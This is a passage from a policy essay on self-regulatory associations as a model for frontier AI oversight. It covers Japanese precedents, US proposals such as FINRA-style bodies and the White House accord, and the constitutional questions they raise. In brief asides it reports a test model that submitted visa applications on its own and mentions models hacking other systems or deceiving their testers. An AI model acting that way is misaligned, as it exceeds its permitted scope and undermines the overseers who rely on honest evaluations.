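The association for stockbrokers has stronger powers, which it gained as a result of a scandal. In 1989 the Ministry of Finance issued guidance against reimbursing favoured clients for stock market losses. In 1991 newspapers revealed that the largest brokers had done so anyway, mostly for big companies, while small investors bore their own losses. Parliament made the payments illegal. In 1992 it created a Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission and gave the Japan Securities Dealers Association, until then an ordinary non-profit, its own legal status in the securities statute. The association can fine members as well as suspend or expel them, and it registers brokers' sales staff on the government's behalf.

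Certification for personal data is much looser. The Personal Information Protection Commission accredits private bodies that handle complaints and write guidelines for the companies that sign up. Those bodies must press participants to follow the guidelines. They are also supposed to consult consumers' representatives, a modest version of the role Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for citizens' groups. A company that dislikes the guidelines can stay out, since the general law applies to it either way.

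Trade associations can also write fair competition codes on advertising, labels and promotional gifts. The Consumer Affairs Agency and the Japan Fair Trade Commission certify the codes, and certification shields the agreement itself from antitrust action. These codes are comparatively easy to police because competitors and shoppers can see a misleading label. Loss compensation, by contrast, was arranged privately between broker and client, and guidance alone did not stop it. Most of what an AI safety rule would cover is also hidden, so the brokers' association is the better model. That association needed the backing of a statute and a government commission.

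### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI law does not provide for certified associations. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force on September 1. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, calls it a non-binding framework law. Article 7 asks companies to use AI and cooperate with government measures. Under Article 13, the government issues guidelines in line with international standards. Under Article 16, it investigates cases in which AI has caused harm and gives companies guidance. Yoshinaga adds that ministries may ask companies for information.

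A company that refuses to cooperate faces no fine, though it may receive guidance or a recommendation. Policymakers have discussed publishing the names of such companies, but there is no formal mechanism for doing so. Without one, publication might conflict with the 1993 ban on treating a company worse because it refused guidance.

Japan's detailed rules for AI companies are in guidelines that are not legally binding. The AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the Prime Minister, adopted a general guideline under Article 13 of the AI law in December 2025. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, are more specific. *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists version 1.1, from March 2025, as the latest. The business guidelines set out ten common principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and give separate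 advice to companies that develop, provide and use AI. For example, they advise developers to check that their data are accurate and analyse them for bias. The ministries call the guidelines a living document and can revise them far faster than a statute can be amended.

The AI Safety Institute develops methods for evaluating AI systems. In 2024 it published a guide to safety evaluation and another to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It has since revised both. Developers can choose whether to use the guides. A supervised association would do similar technical work, but it would also have members and could sanction them.

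The institute's factsheet includes generative AI guidelines written by the Financial Data Utilization Association and two healthcare groups, the Japan Digital Health Alliance and the Healthcare AI Platform Collaborative Innovation Partnership. These guidelines are voluntary and are for companies and hospitals that use AI. The AI Promotion Act covers research, infrastructure, guidelines, training, a national plan and the Strategic Headquarters. It has no procedure for certifying an association, so a group of frontier developers that wanted the crypto association's status would have no statute to apply under.

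### Tokyo's hold on foreign developers

Japan's influence over American and Chinese developers comes mainly from laws on subjects other than AI. Oh-Ebashi notes that an AI service that misuses personal data, infringes copyright or misleads consumers can bring civil or criminal liability under existing laws. These laws address particular harms after they happen, and none lets an official hold back a model because its developer did not test it enough.

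Purchasing gives the Japanese government some influence in advance. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline that, according to Yoshinaga, applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business through procurement and contracts. It covers the models the government buys. Developers can also report on how they follow the voluntary code of conduct that Japan sponsored through the G7 in 2023. By March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute counted 25 organisations that had filed reports, including nine Japanese companies.

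Crypto exchanges show how much harder this would be if Tokyo tried to regulate by registration. Foreign companies sell crypto-assets to Japanese customers without registering, and the Financial Services Agency has issued warnings, published their names and asked app stores to remove their apps. The app store request is a clever use of guidance because only a few companies need to cooperate. A similar request would be awkward for AI because Google runs one of the main app stores and is itself a frontier developer.

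Decentralised exchanges, programs that let people trade tokens directly and need little human involvement once released, are even harder to regulate. In February 2026 the Financial Services Agency acknowledged that there was not yet a clear regulatory approach to them. It was considering duties for the companies whose apps connect Japanese residents to these exchanges, such as explaining the risks and checking identities. Open-weight AI models pose much the same problem. Regulators might similarly place duties on the companies that host them, although a user with enough hardware can run a model without a host.

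Yoshinaga concedes that Japan's approach rests on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail. If it took that step, it would have to require developers to register before it certified an association, because registration is what makes the crypto association's rules binding on companies that do not join. A foreign developer could then register or leave the Japanese market, and Japan would be reluctant to see one leave. It passed the AI Promotion Act partly because it considered itself late in developing and using AI, and Shigeru Ishiba, the prime minister at the time, said he wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it.

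## Existing and planned industry bodies for frontier AI

Japan has a legal form for a supervised association but few frontier developers to put in one. The United States has the developers, and from April 2026 companies, officials and outside experts there put forward one plan after another for an industry body. None had the force of law by early December. These are the main ones, along with their nearest equivalent in China:

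| Body or plan | Companies covered | Funding | Supervisor | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Six members, by choice | Members | None | None |
| Thomas's SRO (proposed April 2026) | Every developer above a compute threshold, by statute | Levy on computing providers | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Extra tests and monitoring; the supervisor can fine a company or suspend a model |
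| Hassabis's standards body (proposed July 2026) | Volunteers at first, later perhaps every frontier model distributed in the US | Leading AI companies | Federal government | None at first |
| Treasury plan (reported July 2026) | Undecided | Undecided | SEC | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported September 2026) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with | Presumably its members | None | Not announced |
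| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Six signatories, by choice | Each company pays for its own measures | A White House task force follows progress | None |
| China's AI safety commitments (December 2024) | 17 companies at first | Each company pays for its own measures | A research institute under the industry ministry | None |

The Frontier Model Forum is the only American body on the list that is already operating. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff publish papers on testing models and managing risks, and in 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. No agency reviews the Forum's work, and a member that ignored its advice would face embarrassment at most. The Forum is closer to a voluntary code than to FINRA, but it lacks the threat of legislation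 that led Australian supermarkets to comply with their code.

### Thomas's design

Thomas, who once worked at the White House budget office, proposed a supervised association in April 2026 and published a full design on July 30. His plan is the most detailed, and it depends on Congress passing a statute that requires every developer with a model above the compute threshold to obey the association's rules. The supervisor would control the threshold, because established companies would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had arranged their affairs to stay outside the rules. A similar power would have helped Japan's Ministry of Finance deal with the housing lenders.

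A rule would start with the association's technical staff, go to its board, and bind members once the supervisor approved it. As a government backstop, the supervisor could also ask for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the association's response was inadequate.

Separate enforcement staff would audit developers from the selection of training data to the monitoring of released models. Every model, including those a company uses only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle, and a formal decision could be appealed to the board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court. The association would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model, while only the supervisor could impose heavy fines or suspend released models. Company safety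 officers who sign off on evaluations might also need a licence from the association, which would make them personally accountable.

The budget would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy. Thomas wants to keep any one developer from having much leverage over the budget, and a levy does this better than FINRA's membership fees. It doesn't fully separate the budget from developers, though, because Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models.

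Thomas also offers a partial answer to the problem of Chinese models. Foreign developers would have to follow the association's rules without a vote or a seat on its board. Cloud companies could offer a foreign closed model only after the association had certified its American version. Businesses that deploy open-weight models could use only those on a public register, and would have to attest that they had not retrained a model to weaken its safeguards. The supervisor would test the registered models at public expense. Thomas admits that none of this would stop a determined individual who had downloaded a model. He argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk, which is plausible for accidents but rather less so for terrorism.

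### Google and Hassabis

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google proposed a body modeled on FINRA, which it called a FARO. Thomas complains that the plans for such a body, including Google's, left out who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that contested a decision or broke a rule. Google looked further ahead than most on foreign models. In the long run it wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

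Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal for a standards body on July 14. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. He hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

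Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes a body that the leading AI companies would fund. Its board would include independent technical experts, people from the open-source community and presumably the companies themselves. The body would test frontier models for safety and security, working with government agencies and laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also develop the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier, a job Thomas would give to the supervisor. Developers would be encouraged, but not required, to publish accounts of their models' abilities and risks, maintain strong cybersecurity and fund safety research.

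At first companies would volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. The transition is the weak point. A company that volunteers gives up a month to any rival that does not, so a requirement is most needed during the voluntary period. It is also unclear who would decide that the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system with independent audits.

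Hassabis's competitors were surprisingly receptive to his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who usually dislikes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. They may have thought the plan workable, and may also have expected to have a large say in running it.

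### The Treasury plan

Within days, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by Claims Journal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled which tests the body would run, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

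AI companies supported the plan because they wanted something more predictable than the administration's recent interventions, and Wall Street firms supported it because they wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Both industries would help set the standards. This is unusual and perhaps the plan's best feature, because banks would take part as likely victims. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted citizens' groups to play roughly that role. Banks are better able to hire experts than citizens' groups are, but they would have little reason to use their influence to address biological weapons.

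Choosing a supervisor was harder. Thomas grants that the SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing self-regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. He would instead build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models. But CAISI was in poor shape to oversee an association. Kahn reported on July 21 that its director had just resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

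### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

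They first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The order would have served the same purpose as Bessent's plan, though it is unclear whether it was a later form of that plan.

The planned body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its founders have not said what it could do to a member that failed a test. They based the plan on FINRA, but it lacks compulsory membership and a supervisor like the SEC, which are the main reasons brokers obey FINRA.

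The authority's reach is also narrow. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg advised Donald Trump against an industry standards body. If Meta and SpaceXAI both stay out, the authority will cover three of the five American developers with the most computing power. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the dominant laboratories of forming a "cartel". The authority had apparently not launched by early December, which is still within its founders' timetable.

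A supervisor could come later. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA model from the supervisor's side. Thomas has described an interim route that needs no new statute. The president would sponsor a voluntary agreement among the developers under the Defense Production Act, CAISI would approve the association's testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. Companies that ignored the guidelines would lose federal sales, though one with enough private customers could decide to accept that loss.

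### The White House accord

On September 29, five days after the news about the Standards Authority, Trump met the heads of the major AI companies, and six of them signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta signed even though Zuckerberg did not want an industry body to police the commitments.

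Under the four commitments, each company is to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, submit to outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review reports on how the controls are working. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

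The arrangement looks much like Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves each company's rules and no court punishes breaches. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the arrangement as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

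The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies agreed on some with Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

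The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they can see much less about whether the audit is any good. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will start a month before the companies' internal standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. The Standards Authority, which is supposed to certify auditors, may not exist yet. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor still lack a full definition, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor.

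### Guidance in Washington

The accord is the closest American equivalent to Japan's administrative guidance. As in Japan, the companies agree partly because of powers that the government holds for other purposes.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's best models, blocking access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

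The June episode resembles MITI's threat to Sumitomo's coal supply, but Washington had more leverage. Sumitomo could run its furnaces on stockpiled coal while it argued, whereas Anthropic's models were off. American developers may have no single ministry to fear, but the episode suggests that the government can use a trade power to much the same effect, at least until someone challenges it in court.

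In August the government tried to make its requests more regular. Leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models, and the administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller AI laboratories were understandably unhappy, since outsiders could not learn which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were. Japan's 1993 Act entitles a company to ask for guidance in writing, so a Japanese company that dares to ask is better off than a start-up that cannot read the American rules.

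The new task force has kept to the same style. Clayton and his three vice chairs held their first official meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. They discussed no new laws or rules. They warned the companies against reporting incidents late, correcting them half-heartedly or dodging responsibility for them, but named no penalty (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications prompted the warning. One vice chair, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems.

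Japanese guidance was effective partly because MITI worked through associations whose members policed one another. The White House has made separate arrangements with six companies, none of which has a formal role in checking the others. The Standards Authority would have members who watch each other but no official for them to report to. Each approach would be more useful if combined with the other.

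The backstop is also hard to predict. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and has dismissed warnings about its risks as "hoaxes", so a threat of tough rules from him is not very credible. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but Congress has been deadlocked. A sudden export control is a more credible threat, since the government has already used one. But companies learn from such a control to avoid whatever alarmed officials last time, and without a published rule they can't tell what might alarm officials next time.

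### China's AI Industry Alliance

The Chinese state runs the AI Industry Alliance, which was founded in October 2017 and is backed by several government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under that ministry, led the alliance's creation and does much of its work.

In December 2024 the alliance published AI safety commitments, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed them. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find serious dangers, protect data, and disclose what their models can and cannot do. On paper, the commitments resemble the White House accord, and neither has penalties.

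Chinese companies have reason to take voluntary safety commitments seriously, because the commitments come from the same state that can keep a product off the market. Under rules in force since 2023, a developer whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the chatbot to the public. Few companies would want officials there to know them as the one that refused to sign. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content, so it gives officials leverage over developers but little information about biological or cyber risks.

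The alliance matters to American plans because its members include companies that an American association could not enrol, some of which release open-weight models. Thomas's register would test those models after they arrive, but only an institution inside China can ask for tests before the weights are released. Capture by the companies is less of a worry because the ministry's own institute runs the alliance. But the ministry is also responsible for the industry's growth, so a rule that delayed DeepSeek's next model would have to come from officials who want DeepSeek to catch up with OpenAI.

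## Legal powers of the association and its supervisor

The Standards Authority and the White House accord have no legal power over anyone. FINRA has a great deal of legal power, but the SEC can overrule it at nearly every step. The SEC's powers help keep the arrangement constitutional, but they also make it slow.

### A rule and a penalty at FINRA

FINRA's Rule 4111 lets it order a brokerage firm with an unusually bad record to set aside cash that the firm can't freely spend. FINRA asked for comments on a draft in May 2019 and filed the rule with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC published it, collected comments of its own and approved it at the end of July 2021, just inside the 240 days that the statute allows after publication. The rule took effect in January 2022. At that pace, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model that prompted the rule. (Fee changes and some minor rules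 take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.)

The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative. The SEC rarely edits them, according to Thomas, but FINRA writes its rules knowing that the SEC could.

A disciplinary case usually begins with an examination or a complaint. FINRA's enforcement staff bring charges before a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, and finally to a federal appeals court. An appeal to the SEC suspended a fine automatically, but until recently it did not suspend an expulsion.

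That gap mattered when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities. FINRA alleged that Alpine had taken more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*.

Expulsion is so severe because brokers generally must join a self-regulator, and FINRA is the only registered national securities association. Congress has imposed this requirement since 1983, as Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out. Before then, a dealer could stay out and answer directly to the SEC, much as a Japanese crypto exchange can stay out of its association today.

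The SEC once had less control over the exchanges. According to an article from the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government stood ready to intervene. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress put more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions under SEC approval or review. Cato expects federal control of a FINRA for AI to grow in the same way, because a private body that can keep a company out of the market will attract demands for close federal control.

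### Horse racing and private power

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and neither may hand its power to a private company. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to regulate only if a government agency really controls it. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US government's view of the doctrine. It cites a 1940 case in which the Supreme Court let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices because a federal commission could accept, reject or change them.

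Horse racing has tested how much control a government supervisor needs over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. Congress copied much of the securities law and made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and antitrust, the supervisor. But it did not give the FTC the SEC's power to change rules. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's views.

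In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the statute down for this reason. Congress soon gave the FTC the same power as the SEC to rewrite rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking process have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The courts still disagree about enforcement. In June 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026) notes in the panel's opinion that the authority can investigate, search, subpoena, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine afterwards but has no say over the lawsuits, and the authority's penalties normally apply during an appeal. Duncan compares this to a city that lets car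 enthusiasts with radar guns stop drivers and write tickets, while the police only review the fines.

One of his examples is a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the commission declined to review the decision.

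Sauer and colleagues reply that the FTC controls enforcement because it approves the rules on searches, subpoenas and hearings and can review any penalty afresh. In their example, the authority uses a video of the race to decide whether a jockey hit a horse too often with a riding crop. The FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority's decision is in effect only a recommendation. The Sixth Circuit accepted the government's general argument in December 2025.

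The government's argument is convincing for the video but much less so for the trailer, because no later review can undo a search. This matters for AI because much of an AI association's enforcement would be searches of training records, internal messages and unreleased models. Duncan's opinion suggests a way to protect such a body by listing powers that the SEC has over FINRA and the FTC lacks over the horse-racing authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take enforcement away from FINRA, remove FINRA's board members for cause and end its official status. Only the SEC can bring civil suits under the securities statute. An AI statute could copy the whole list, though Duncan declined to say whether even FINRA is constitutional.

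The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so little has changed so far. The authority still operates in most racing states, though not in Louisiana or West Virginia. In August 2026 the government and the authority each asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and Sauer and colleagues urged the justices to take that case before a similar one from Oklahoma.

### Alpine's expulsion

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned Alpine and ordered it to stop certain conduct. Alpine sued. FINRA then concluded that the firm was violating the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

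Alpine's lawyers argued that if FINRA is private, it uses government power with too little supervision. If it is part of the government, they argued, its leaders hold office illegally, because the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint federal officers.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were unanimous on this point but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). As the *Yale Journal on Regulation* explains, they treated expulsion as different from other penalties because the firm has to close its securities business, and a later win at the SEC can't bring it back. An individual whom FINRA bars can at least do other work while appealing.

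The Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 federal district judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to FINRA because it is a private entity (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). She also ruled that Alpine's demand for a jury trial belongs in an appeals court.

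FINRA has therefore kept nearly all its powers, but other brokers are still suing. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which two firms and a former chief executive argue that FINRA can cut off a firm's access to the market just by publishing a complaint, before the SEC has reviewed it. An AI association would have the same power over reputations, and probably more, since a public charge that a model helps make weapons could drive away customers within a day.

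An AI association would also raise Alpine's problem more often. FINRA rarely expels a firm, but an association that tests every model before release would regularly decide that one isn't ready. A developer that has to wait can keep selling its older models, so it is closer to the barred individual than to Alpine. Its lawyers would answer that a few months' delay can cost billions of dollars that the developer couldn't recover by winning an appeal.

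The statute could settle much of this by setting a default. If the law forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a certificate from the supervisor, and the association only recommends whether to grant one, the association's role would resemble that of the coal boards in 1940. A slow review would then delay the developer instead of exposing the public to risk. If developers may release a model unless someone stops them, every appeal works in favour of release. Cato proposes fixed deadlines for the agency's review, along with rules on whether a company may release a model with interim safeguards while it appeals. A certificate system would need such deadlines, because the supervisor would have to approve every model.

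### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

Congress used to protect the heads of many agencies from dismissal so that they could resist political pressure. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case that arose after Donald Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. Thomas writes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervisor over another.

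Thomas thinks this makes the association's own board more valuable, because the president can't dismiss the governors of a private non-profit. Thomas would give them staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them, so that a new president couldn't replace them all at once. Rules on dangerous models might then survive a change of government.

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm and policy centre, argues that people who enforce federal law must be officers whom the president can remove and whose appointment involves Congress. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) therefore concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. The foundation has made the same argument in a pending case against the SEC. Howell rejected a version of the argument in April, but the Supreme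 Court has not ruled on it.

The association also faces a democratic objection that doesn't depend on the Appointments Clause. Voters can punish a president whose agency lets a dangerous model through, but they have no way to punish a governor of a private association, who may owe the seat to other governors and to the industry.

Thomas's board would probably be less independent than he hopes, because the nondelegation cases weigh against that independence. Duncan counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's governors as one reason FINRA differs from the horse-racing authority, whose board removes its own members. Only Thomas's board could remove its members, so it would resemble the horse-racing authority's in this respect. Thomas's supervisor could also rewrite the association's rules and hear appeals from its decisions, and it would answer to the president.

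The board could still make interference slower and more visible. A president could order an agency head to stop enforcing a testing rule, and outsiders might never find out. With an association, the supervisor would have to overrule a published rule or finding. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons, which a court could review. This helps only if the president is trying to loosen the rules. It wouldn't have protected Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, because a president keeps those powers whatever the association decides.

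### What needs a statute

A president can set up a voluntary body without Congress by using the Defense Production Act and federal purchasing, as Thomas described. Thomas thinks the Act would also shield the companies from antitrust liability. The nondelegation doctrine is a much smaller obstacle for a voluntary body, because a company that dislikes the body's decisions can leave.

Only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the association's rules the force of law. Thomas would also need a statute to turn CAISI into a full supervisor and to create a lasting antitrust exception. In the *Washington Examiner*, Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, calls compulsory membership the "constitutional hinge". He would start with a voluntary body, as the brokers did, and require the supervisor to review serious sanctions before they take effect. He would also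 end any compulsory regime after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

An expiry date is a reasonable check on a body that might become a cartel. It also gives members a reason to wait, since a developer facing an expensive rule in the fourth year could spend its money lobbying against renewal.

Thomas leaves large fines to the supervisor, which avoids the nondelegation problem, but agencies' own power to fine is in doubt. The Supreme Court scheduled a case for its November 2026 sitting on whether the Labor Department may impose civil penalties through its in-house courts, according to Law360's *Up Next At High Court*. If the Court rules that it may not, an AI supervisor might have to seek many of its fines before a jury. Withholding a certificate would probably be legally safer than a fine, and it would be a heavier penalty for most developers.

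### Who has to join

Thomas concedes that his threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. His wording also covers only companies that already maintain such a model. A newcomer training its first large model would have no duties until training finished, and by then its staff could already be using the model. California's law avoids this by covering developers that have begun a large training run.

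Thomas wants the supervisor to eventually replace the compute figure with a test of capability. That would be more accurate, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it, so a company would have to submit its model to find out whether the rules applied. Compute is more practical because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. It would make sense to use compute to determine who must submit models for testing, and the test results to determine what else they must do. Anthropic has proposed company-level financial triggers instead. Those are easier to audit, but a start-up with little revenue and a very capable model could fall below them.

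Hoefer and Cato agree with Thomas that the government should set the threshold. One reason is that members might set it to suit themselves. Another is probably legal, since a private body that chose whom it governed would be hard to describe as subordinate to its supervisor. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body itself would develop the benchmarks that define a frontier model. That is harmless while membership is voluntary, but if membership were compulsory, the supervisor would need to approve the benchmarks.

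### Choosing a supervisor that understands the rules

The SEC, which would supervise the AI association under the Treasury plan, could check whether the association had consulted the public, followed its own procedures and treated small developers fairly. It couldn't judge whether a proposed biology test would detect a dangerous model. The FTC has much the same limitation in overseeing horseshoe rules. Congress gave it the power to change the rule, but the judges in the horse-racing cases considered only its legal powers, not whether its staff had any knowledge of horses.

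Thomas sees drawbacks in each of the other candidates. He thinks the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission have too much political baggage, the Energy Department has no regulatory culture, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome. He considers a new independent agency the cleanest choice, but one that could take years to set up.

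Thomas settles on CAISI but would split it. The staff who test frontier models before release would form the core of a new supervisor within the Commerce Department. Those who develop standards and assess foreign models would stay with CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator. Commerce usually promotes industry, but Thomas accepts this because he thinks every agency will now follow the president's politics anyway.

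Cato would divide oversight by type of risk. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI set the thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them. Each rule would then be reviewed by officials who understand the danger, though not necessarily the models. But some of the most worrying behaviour, such as a model deceiving its testers, falls outside every existing department's remit.

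Even CAISI would struggle to judge some rules. Three specialists, two of whom used to advise government agencies on AI, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models soon score near the maximum on the standard tests, published results leave out their uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. Skilled testers are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. If the association proposed that developers may release any model that scores below 20 percent on a set of virology questions, the supervisor would need to know whether that threshold marks a real difference in danger, which perhaps nobody knows.

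CAISI could still usefully repeat the association's test on the same model, just as the FTC can easily review the riding-crop case by watching the same video. It could also try to get round the test, and refuse to approve a rule whose results it couldn't reproduce. It would need computing power, security clearances, staff who can do the testing themselves, and a right to access the models. At present, outside evaluators get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, so a developer could decline to supply the model that would show a rule to be too weak.

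## What the association can learn about its members

Supporters of self-regulation expect an association to learn much more about developers than government testers can. They usually treat three claims as one: that the association will have better experts than the government can hire, that members will tell it things they would never tell an official, and that it will pass on what it learns to the state. Any of these can be true without the others. The American nuclear industry's association has excellent inspectors and hears a great deal from its members, but it doesn't publish its ratings, and for years it could not get one member to fix a badly run plant.

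### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

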